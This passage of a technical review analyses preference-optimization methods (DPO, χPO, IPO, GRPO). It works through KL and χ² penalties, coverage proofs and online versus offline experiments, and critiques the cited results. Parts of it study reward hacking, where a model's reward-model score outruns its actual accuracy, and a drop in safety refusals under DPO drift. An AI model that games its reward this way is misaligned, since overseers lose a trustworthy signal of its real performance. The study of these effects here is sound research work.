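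A model could lose as many refusals with far less drift. Grouping all answers into refusals and non-refusals cannot raise a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two refusal rates is a lower limit on the full divergence. If the refusal rate falls from 74.4% to 33.4%, the reverse KL must be at least 0.37 nats per response on the unsafe prompts. If one prompt in a hundred is unsafe and the model does not change on the others, the average over all prompts could be as low as 0.004 nats. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, the 92,000 Reddit comparisons would support at least a thousand times that much drift.

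A true KL penalty at β = 0.1 would also permit such a shift whenever the reward model scored harmful answers 0.18 higher than refusals, which corresponds to judges choosing the harmful answer 54% of the time. A developer would have to measure refusals or KL separately on unsafe prompts to notice the change.

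## A proof that a KL penalty is too weak

DPO does not reliably enforce the KL penalty from which it is derived. Even a method that enforced the penalty on every response the model generates could still perform badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that for any number of preference pairs there are problems on which no value of β works well. They also propose χ²-preference optimization (χPO), a variant of DPO with a stricter penalty.

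They first ask whether over-optimization happens because the stored pairs lack the information needed to avoid it or because existing methods misuse the information the pairs contain. A better method can help only in the second case. Their results support the second explanation, at least for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Coverage and pessimism

The reward estimates in RLHF and DPO are reliable only for the kinds of response that the data contain. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote all the stored responses, and they measure how well the data cover another model π by its coverage coefficient:

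C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A model that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that response with probability 50%, and 10,000 if the reference model gives it with probability one in ten thousand.

The number of pairs needed to match a target model grows with such a coefficient. With a good method, the number depends only on how well the data cover the target, a property that theorists call single-policy concentrability, whereas with a poor one it depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce, even if nobody wants that model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs, for a simplified class of models, that the guarantees for PPO and DPO are of this weaker kind.

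Methods obtain the stronger guarantee through pessimism, judging each response by a cautious estimate of its reward. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.6 after a thousand comparisons, and another has 0.7 after two. A greedy method chooses the second, but a pessimistic method chooses the first because the highest estimate among many poorly measured responses is often too high.

### A rare response under two penalties

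A KL penalty only mildly discourages a model from moving probability to rare responses. Suppose training raises one response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 and halves the probability of every other response. The raised response adds 0.5 · log(5,000), or about 4.3 nats, to the reverse KL. The others subtract 0.35, so the total is about 3.9 nats. The raised response contributes 0.5 · 5,000 = 2,500 to the coverage coefficient.

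The χ² divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses from the reference model. It equals (C − 1)/2, which is about 1,250 here. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.39 units of reward, while a χ² penalty subtracts 125.

The larger number is more useful because it reflects how much the reward estimate can mislead. Suppose the estimate is exactly right except for this rare response, which it overrates by 2. The root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is only √(0.0001 · 2²) = 0.02. After training, the rare response makes up half the output, so the average error is 1. In general, if the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is ε, the average error on another model's responses can reach ε · √C. Here that limit is 0.02 · 50 = 1, which the example attains.

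The move appears to gain 1 unit of reward, and its KL penalty is 0.39, so the penalized objective favours it. The χ² penalty grows in proportion to C, while the possible error grows only with the square root of C. With this penalty, the apparent gain can exceed the penalty by at most about ε²/(2β), which is 0.002 here, and the response's probability would rise only to about 0.2%.

### Four responses and an unlucky dataset

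To show that no choice of β fixes the KL penalty, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with four responses and n preference pairs. An ordinary response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0.

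The learner knows everything except which of the two rare responses is the good one. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the labels equally well, so the learner may pick the wrong one.

The table shows the resulting models for 1,000 pairs after a wrong pick. The KL columns apply to both DPO and RLHF with an exactly enforced penalty, because the two have the same optimum.

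| β | KL: ordinary | KL: bad rare response | χPO: ordinary | χPO: bad rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |

Nobody could expect the learner to find the good rare response. But the data cover the ordinary response well, so a method should not do far worse than that response. The KL-penalized model does far worse when β is 0.05.

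On this problem alone, a developer could choose a suitable β, such as 0.145, at which the KL-penalized model gives the ordinary response 94% of the time. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, on which the ordinary response is only 0.05 better than the alternatives. At β = 0.145, the probability of the ordinary response on this prompt rises only from 50% to 59%. Raising it to 90% requires β = 0.023, but then the model almost always gives the bad rare response on the first prompt. At β = 0.013, χPO gives the ordinary response 90% of the time on the second prompt and the bad rare response less than 2% of the time on the first.

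Under the KL penalty, the loss of reward at the best β shrinks no faster than 1/log n with n pairs, while for χPO the rate is 1/√n. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32. These are worst-case rates. Huang and colleagues design a new problem for each n, allow only two possible reward functions and resolve the tie in the least favourable way. The proof rules out a general guarantee for KL penalties, but it does not show how often real training runs fail.

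### One added term in the loss

The derivation of χPO follows DPO's, which writes a response's reward as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. More generally, if the penalty is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, the derivative of f replaces the logarithm.

A pure χ² penalty causes one difficulty. Its optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula fails for them. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty to the χ² penalty, which keeps every probability positive. With z standing for π/π_ref, this gives

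f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z · log z, with derivative φ(z) = z + log z

The function φ is the new link function, which converts a probability ratio into a reward. Let z_w and z_l be the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The prompt term cancels as before, and the loss on one pair is

−log σ(β · (Δ + z_w − z_l))

The only changes from DPO are the difference z_w − z_l and a clipping step that keeps the quantity inside the sigmoid within a fixed range.

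The added term reduces how far a given reward gap moves the model. Suppose one response stays at its reference probability, another has a reward 1 higher, and β is 0.1. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the better response's probability by about 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the multiplier z satisfies z + log z = 1 + 1/β = 11, so z is about 8.8. The largest possible multiplier grows exponentially with the reward range divided by β under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the mixed penalty.

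### What χPO guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that, to come within a given distance of any target model's reward, χPO needs a number of preference pairs proportional to that target's coverage coefficient, regardless of other models' coverage. Since the reference model has a coefficient of 1, χPO should never end up much worse than it, given enough data.

The theorem requires the following:

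- The reference model wrote both responses in every pair.
- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards in a bounded range.
- The network can represent the optimal model under the mixed penalty.
- The implicit rewards stay within a known bound.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as all known bounds of this type do.

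Huang and colleagues also prove that the Bradley-Terry condition is essential. If preferences can take any form, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the target's coverage. For that setting, they propose a version of χPO that trains the model repeatedly against itself and needs broader coverage.

The user still has to choose β. Too large a value keeps the model from reaching the target, and too small a value lets it exploit errors in the reward estimate. The best value depends on the target's coverage coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select β from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n is safe, but then the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the coefficient.

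For whole responses, the guarantee covers only small amounts of drift. The coverage coefficient is at least exp(KL), where KL is the reverse KL per response, so it is at least 22,000 for a target 10 nats from the reference and exceeds 10²¹ for one 50 nats away. The theorem is useful only if the coefficient is well below n, the number of pairs, so the target's KL has to be below log n. For the 92,000 Reddit comparisons, that is 11.4 nats. The law of Aouad and colleagues, which is derived differently, gives the same figure when every comparison is relevant to every post.

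### χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries

To compare χPO with DPO, Huang and colleagues used each method to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarization data. Both methods used the AdamW optimizer at the same learning rate, in separate runs of one, two and four passes over the data. GPT-4o compared the final models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table shows the average win rate over three seeds, with its standard error.

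| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods performed about equally. χPO's advantage grew with longer training and became very large at the smaller β, where DPO collapsed. In two-pass runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass and then fell, while χPO's kept improving before levelling off. Huang and colleagues also measured reverse KL on fresh samples, averaged over two seeds, and found that χPO stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β. They report these values only in a plot.

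χPO did not remove over-optimization altogether, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between the first and fourth pass. The paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten. They are also both fairly small. Because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, the fairest comparison would match the two methods by KL, or include DPO runs at larger β.

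The method in these runs also differed from the one in the theorem. The raw probability ratio z made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used z^a + g · log z as the link function and chose a (¼ or 1) and g (0.1 or 1) by a small grid search. In their listed settings, a was 1 in only one of the six rows, the run with β = 0.05 and two passes. The other five used the fourth root of the ratio, which corresponds to a penalty between KL and χ². DPO had no comparable settings to tune, so part of χPO's advantage may come from the search.

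### Displacement under the new loss

Huang and colleagues study the statistical side of over-optimization, the errors a method makes when inferring from limited data. They set aside the effects of the optimization process, which were enough to lower the chosen response's probability in the single-token experiments.

Their four-response problem contains a statistical version of displacement. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalized model lowers the probability of the ordinary response from 50% to 4%, and that of the fourth response to nearly zero. Every response in the data loses probability because the estimated reward favours one that the data never contained. χPO instead raises the probability of the ordinary response.

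χPO offers less protection when displacement comes from similar gradients. Its loss multiplies the chosen response's gradient by 1 + z_w and the rejected response's by 1 + z_l. The ratios z_w and z_l are both 1 at the start of training, so the first step points in the same direction as DPO's. The weights then diverge as the rejected response's probability falls faster. If the invented vectors for No and Never are treated as fixed gradients, No loses about 11% of its probability before the weights differ enough for it to recover.

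Long responses rarely allow such a recovery. In the refusal experiment, Llama's chosen responses lost 48 nats on average, which makes their ratio e⁻⁴⁸, or practically zero. If the rejected response has fallen as far, both weights are 1, the χPO gradient again points in the same direction as DPO's, and the loss hardly differs from DPO's. Of the three models with the same margin, the added term z_w − z_l is 1.6 for model A and 8 for model C, but only 0.008 for model B, where the ratios of both stored responses had fallen to nearly zero. When a long response gains 10 nats, its ratio is 22,000 and dominates the loss, which helps explain why the raw ratio was unstable.

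### The fine-tuning term as a form of pessimism

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss limited the damage in the refusal experiment. The term also has a theoretical justification, as *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives such a term from the principle of pessimism.

Their method, VPO, looks for a reward function that fits the labels but does not promise too much. It adds to the preference loss a multiple α of the highest value that any model could achieve under that reward, after subtracting the KL penalty. This value equals β · log Z, where Z is the normalizer from the DPO derivation. Labels fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so Cen and colleagues choose the constant that makes the average reward zero over some fixed set of responses. Averaging the formula for the reward over that set then gives

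β · log Z = −β · average of log(π/π_ref)

Penalizing a high value is therefore the same as rewarding high probability on those responses. This gives the familiar fine-tuning term if they are the chosen responses, and a forward KL penalty with weight α · β if they are samples from the reference model. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for VPO when the reward is a linear function of known features.

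A related 2024 analysis by Zhihan Liu and colleagues covers general models, but it assumes that the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in it. Huang and colleagues argue that neural networks of a fixed architecture do not satisfy this condition, and prove that the guarantee can fail without it.

The convexity assumption is needed because the fine-tuning term reverses the order of two steps. The pessimistic ideal is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. Fine-tuning with this term amounts to first finding the reward whose best achievable value is lowest, then finding the best model for that reward. The two orders give the same answer if the set of rewards is convex.

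In the four-response problem, the two candidate rewards fit the data equally well and have the same achievable value. No weight on the fine-tuning term separates them, so the method can return the model that favours the bad rare response. If the average of the two rewards were also allowed, the method would select it, because it gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5, which lowers the achievable value. At β = 0.05, the resulting model would give the ordinary response 99.8% of the time instead of 4%.

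This counterexample allows only two models, neither of which is the reference. A real network can represent many more, so the fine-tuning term may still be useful in practice. However, the counterexample shows that the pessimistic derivation cannot serve as a general guarantee for language models.

### Later tests

The largest independent comparison comes from a team with a competing method. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often the models' answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2. They report results from each method's best epoch.

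| Model | Their method, PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so χPO clearly beat the fine-tuning term on Mistral but not on Llama. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, and χPO's guarantee does not apply to such data. Reporting the best epoch also hides any decline in later epochs, which χPO was designed to prevent.

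Barla and colleagues show the effect of mismatched data in a test with three responses. When the reference model had generated the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. But χPO failed when the reference model gave the best response a probability of only 0.00025, although that response made up 93% of the data. Its penalty treats a response as uncertain whenever the reference model rarely gives it, however often judges have compared it. Much of this failure comes from the penalty alone, since with β = 0.001 and a reward advantage of 0.5, the χ² optimum gives the best response a probability of only about 12%, even if the reward estimate is perfect.

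Other researchers have extended χPO without testing how well it controls drift. *SquareχPO* (2025), for instance, adapts it to provide differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any single record in its training data.

PEPO keeps the KL penalty. It splits the preference data into separate parts, trains a DPO-style model on each, and gives a response a high probability only if all the models do. This is equivalent to maximizing the lowest reward estimate among the models, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The stronger coverage guarantee holds for this procedure, but only in the tabular case, where every prompt and response has a separate entry, and the bound grows with the size of the table. A KL penalty can therefore be enough if the reward estimate is pessimistic. The proof by Huang and colleagues concerns KL penalties applied to reward estimates without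 this pessimism, as in standard RLHF and DPO.

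## The same penalty in online training

A KL penalty on a model's own responses carries no general guarantee, but it acts on whatever the model currently writes, which the DPO loss never does. Several experiments compare the two settings, but they need careful interpretation because online training changes three things at once: the penalty covers new responses, a reward or preference model judges those responses, and β may weigh drift against a reward on a different scale.

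### Quality at equal drift

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in scale by using the IPO loss in both settings. Their offline runs used pairs from a stored dataset. Their online runs sampled two responses from the model at each step, and a preference model picked the winner. The preference model was trained only on the stored pairs, so online training used no extra human judgements.

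The experiments covered Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. As in the team's comparison of six losses, an 11-billion-parameter model relabelled all the pairs and judged the results. The trained models and the online preference model each had 770 million parameters. To measure drift, the team sampled the trained model's responses to 256 prompts and estimated the reverse KL per response.

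Quality rose and then fell as KL grew, both offline and online. At a given KL, the online models generally won more comparisons. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Offline training had more chances to produce a good result, because its results pool three learning rates, three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and two training lengths, while the online runs used one configuration at β = 0.1. But online training takes more computation, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

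Sampling from the current model therefore did not prevent over-optimization. The decline occurred partly because the online preference model became less accurate as the trained model moved away from the stored pairs. The offline curves pool all values of β, so they do not show how far a model drifts at a given β, and neither does the frontier in the original DPO experiments.

The paper's main text also gives IPO's target margin as β/2, which would mean that a larger β weakens the regularization. Its appendix gives the usual 1/(2β), which matches the paper's description of β as the regularization strength.

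### Why the online runs did better

Online training may do better because it uses far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every response pair and preference label from an online run. Offline training on this data in its original order reproduces the online run, apart from hardware rounding differences. They then shuffled the data, so the model no longer trained on each pair at the step when it was generated. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but after full shuffling, offline training did little better than training on the fixed dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training.

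The shuffled record contained feedback on all the new responses, so having that feedback does not by itself explain the advantage of online IPO. A pair seems to help most when the current model could plausibly have written it.

Better stored responses did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a model that had finished online training, offline training on those pairs barely improved the starting model. Tang and colleagues consider this a failure of the theory, which they interpret to mean that training should produce a model better than the one that generated the data. But IPO maximizes the win rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The model that generated the data wins half the time against itself, so at β = 0.1 it scores below zero if its KL divergence exceeds 5 nats. The untrained reference model has zero divergence, so it cannot score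 below zero. An optimum near the reference is therefore consistent with the theory.

A third explanation concerned how accurately the models rank stored pairs, judged by the sign of the margin. The offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and the online models about half or fewer, yet the online models wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy was only weakly related to win rate, much as in the Reddit sweep. The probability of the chosen responses fell in every setting, and it fell most offline.

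To test whether the paired loss caused the gap, the team replaced it with plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses. Online training still outperformed offline training except on Chat Arena. This time, offline training on the shuffled record matched online training, so coverage may matter more for this loss. The gap narrowed only slowly as models grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

Offline training did improve when the data was close to the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the fine-tuned reference model gave better results than pairs written entirely by later models, even when the two responses in the later pairs differed more in quality. This fits the coverage requirement in the theory of DPO and IPO, and developers can use the finding without any online sampling.

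In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues object that an offline method without DPO's defects might compare more favorably with online training, and that some explanations of DPO's weakness do not apply to their method. The experiments by Tang and colleagues cannot settle this because none of their offline losses includes a separate penalty on sampled responses.

### Online IPO and online DPO

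Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, studied online versions of several offline losses. For each prompt, the model writes two new responses y and y′, and a preference model estimates the probability p that y is better. The loss is then

p · L(y chosen, y′ rejected) + (1 − p) · L(y′ chosen, y rejected)

DPO has no finite optimal margin when each pair has a single label, but with these graded labels, β still affects the optimum as long as the preference model is never completely certain.

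For IPO, the team proved that the average online update equals the gradient of a familiar objective: the model's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus β times the reverse KL. Training comes to rest only at a model that satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β) / Z

where g(y) is the win rate of y against responses from π itself. This puts a limit on drift. The average of g over the model's own responses is exactly one half, so the reverse KL equals 1/(2β) − log Z, and log Z cannot be negative because g is never negative. At the resting point, the model is at most 5 nats per response from the reference at β = 0.1, and at most 0.5 nats at β = 1. Offline IPO has a similar limit of 1/β at its ideal optimum, but only if the stored pairs cover every response. A real network may also stop before it reaches such a point, or overshoot it.

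In online DPO, β alone does not limit how far the policy can drift from the reference model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, and the drift at that optimum also grows with the spread of rewards.

The experiments used 770-million-parameter models that summarized news articles. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on the TL;DR comparisons of Reddit summaries, labelled the new responses, and Google's PaLM 2 judged the final summaries. The comparisons used each method's best β and number of steps. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons against online DPO and 79% against ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. Online IPO and online DPO scored about equally at small values of β, but IPO's score fell much faster as β rose. Runs with a larger β needed more steps to reach their best result.

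In the appendix, Calandriello and colleagues compare online and offline versions of both losses across the same kind of sweep. The online versions did much better, but the team says the setup "favours tremendously online methods" because the starting model already wrote good summaries, which the online runs could sample from the first step. The online models also trained on news articles, like those in the test, while the stored pairs came from Reddit. The team measured win rates, so the results don't show which version drifted further at the same β.

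### The same β on different scales

The best β in that study differed greatly between methods, although the model, task and judge were the same. The last column shows the margin each objective favours at its best β when 60% of judges prefer one response.

| Online method | Best β | Favoured margin, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 5 | 0.08 |
| SLiC | 10 | 0.10 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 0.05 | 8.1 |

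The best β values for IPO, DPO and SLiC differ by up to a factor of ten, but they correspond to nearly the same margin on a close decision. The three losses apparently work best with about the same restraint. The grid had only five values, so the close match is partly luck.

Reinforcement learning had by far the lowest β, and its optimum allows margins about 80 times as wide. It also produced the worst summaries. But its runs may not have come near that optimum, so the table doesn't show that it drifted 80 times as far or that drift caused the poor summaries.

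The best β for one method may not suit another, even when both have the same optimum. Calandriello and colleagues also tested IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, two methods that sample from a blend of the trained and reference models. They proved that both converge to the same model for the same β and blend. At the same blend, IPO-MD worked best at β = 1 and Nash-MD-PG at β = 0.008. If both had converged, their best β values should have matched. The methods scale their updates differently and used different learning rates, so they follow different paths and stop at different points.

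DPO with partly new data adds another scale. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyzes training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. The DPO gradient is then approximately that of

β/2 · (fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses + β/2 · reverse KL)

The penalty now covers the model's own responses, but with half the usual coefficient, and the objective weighs it against the log probability of the chosen responses instead of a reward. At β = 0.1, one nat of drift counts as much as a 0.05-nat drop in that log probability. The penalty therefore does little to limit drift, and the model moves towards whatever distribution the chosen responses came from, by an amount that depends on the data.

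Developers therefore have to tune β separately for each setting. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes sweeps of β, the learning rate and the batch size for offline and for online DPO.

### Feedback on new responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common online method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo et al., 2026) compared it with DPO at four values of β. The paper's models turn a request such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates that set a loudspeaker's equalizer. The reward comes from about 90,000 user reactions to different settings.

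The table shows how often each model answered in the required format on types of requests that did not appear in training. The two starting models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

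GRPO has no KL penalty at β = 0, so the penalty cannot have preserved the format. The reward gave every malformed answer −1, the lowest possible score, so training discouraged such answers as soon as the model produced them. The DPO baseline learned from pairs of coordinates, one rated above the other, which included no malformed answers to discourage. The experiment therefore shows the value of feedback on new responses but provides little evidence about the KL penalty.

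With DPO, the smaller model kept the format more often at higher values of β, as expected from the usual reading of β. The larger model's success rate instead fell from 69% to 10% as β rose from 0.5 to 1.

The DPO result at β = 0 is odd because the DPO loss multiplies the margin by β, so at zero it equals log 2 for every model and has no gradient. Unless the software used a different loss, training would have left the model unchanged, and the 0% would describe the untrained model under the short prompt used in training. With a longer prompt that explained the task, the untrained models kept the format 54% and 100% of the time. In some of these runs, a low β may therefore have failed to teach the format instead of destroying it.

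β also has a different meaning in the two halves of the table. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If half of a group has a reward of 0.50 and the other half 0.51, their scores become −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1. A β of 0.5 in GRPO is a price per standard deviation of reward within the group. In DPO the same number applies to the log-odds of people's choices.

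If 73% of judges prefer one of two responses, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between them is 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin is then 10 nats for DPO and for RLHF with the correct rewards. For online IPO, the gap in win rate is 0.23, so the optimal margin is 2.3 nats. For an evenly split GRPO group, the gap after normalization is 2, and a penalty that balanced it would allow a margin of 20 nats. These margins differ for the same β and preference, even before any difference in learning rate or training length.

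New feedback also appears to matter for protein models. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO at equal numbers of calls to a scoring program. It measured results by TM-score, which rates how closely a predicted protein structure matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. The two methods hardly differed with 100 calls. With 1,000 calls, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many calls it had. The comparison equalized the amount of feedback rather than the KL, and it covered one protein with five seeds.

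None of these comparisons changes only where the penalty applies. Tang and colleagues kept the loss constant, but their online runs also used judgments of the new responses. GRPO at β = 0 kept the feedback but removed the penalty. Isolating the penalty would require training DPO on stored pairs as usual and adding a KL penalty on new, unjudged responses. Without that experiment, the advantage of online training at equal KL is not evidence for the penalty itself.

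### Online penalties that did not hold

A KL penalty on new responses does not guarantee good results at the coefficients people use. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model with GRPO to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. GRPO lowered the model's success rate from 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with β = 0.01. As expected, the larger β did less damage.

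*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a sharper failure on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the reward dropped to zero at around step 900. The paper tested no other coefficient in this setup and notes that a stronger penalty may delay or prevent the collapse, as it did for a related objective. The run shows that a coefficient can be too small to prevent collapse, but the drop in reward does not establish how the KL itself behaved.

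The way software computes the penalty can weaken it further. Many GRPO implementations estimate the KL for each sampled token as

ρ − 1 − log ρ, with ρ = π_ref/π

The average of this quantity over the model's samples is the reverse KL. But the software treats those samples as fixed when it differentiates the quantity. The derivative with respect to log π is then 1 − ρ, and averaging the resulting gradient over the samples gives the gradient of the forward KL.

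The two gradients weight new behaviour very differently. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.5. Its weight in the reverse KL gradient is log 5,000, or 8.5, and grows as the token becomes more probable relative to the reference. Its weight in the usual estimator is 0.9998 and can never exceed 1. If a token has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the estimator pushes its probability back up with a weight of 4. The measured reverse KL can therefore keep rising during training while the penalty barely opposes it.

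*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes GRPO's KL penalty as mostly restoring probabilities that have fallen too low. GRPO also clips its reward term to keep each update small, and the clipping favours increases in probability over decreases. The model grows steadily more certain of its answers even with the penalty.

Tang and colleagues' online result does not depend on this estimator, because the penalty in the IPO loss follows the gradient of the reverse KL when it is applied to freshly sampled pairs. Two online methods can therefore be written with the same β and the same KL term but resist drift in different directions.

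### Offline training followed by online training

Many developers run DPO first and train online afterwards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a higher, more cautious β in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then trained each model online on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average of three small reward models as the reward. They measured reward hacking by adding up how far the reward models' score exceeded actual accuracy, both relative to their starting values. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

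The evidence is weak because the coefficient of the online penalty was also proportional to β, so the three runs differed in both stages. Three runs would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, which is too often to support the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level.

The hacking measure is also fragile because it divides each reward by its starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two scores reached −3 million. Dividing by that constant would produce such a number if the first batch contained no correct answers and about a third of the answers in a later batch were correct. Any correct answer would then push the gap far below zero, which the measure counts as no hacking, so the low-β run would look safe almost regardless of what the model did.

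Sahoo and colleagues argue that a larger β makes the model's answers more uniform, which leaves it less room to improve honestly. But the entropy of the three models after DPO was nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in their appendix has entropy rising with β, which contradicts their explanation. The experiment doesn't show that conservative offline training is dangerous, but it also doesn't support the common assumption that such training protects the later stage.

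Stylianou and colleagues reversed the order, continuing to train their GRPO models with DPO at β = 1 and with those models as the reference. They sampled the preference pairs from the GRPO models and added the highest-rated settings where the models had missed them. In the best result, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the setting that users liked most. Four repeats of that configuration averaged 0.58. But DPO raised the score in four of the ten configurations and lowered it in six. In three of the ten, the share of correctly formatted answers fell by 20 to 26 points, although the reference model had learned the format and β was the highest value in their sweep.
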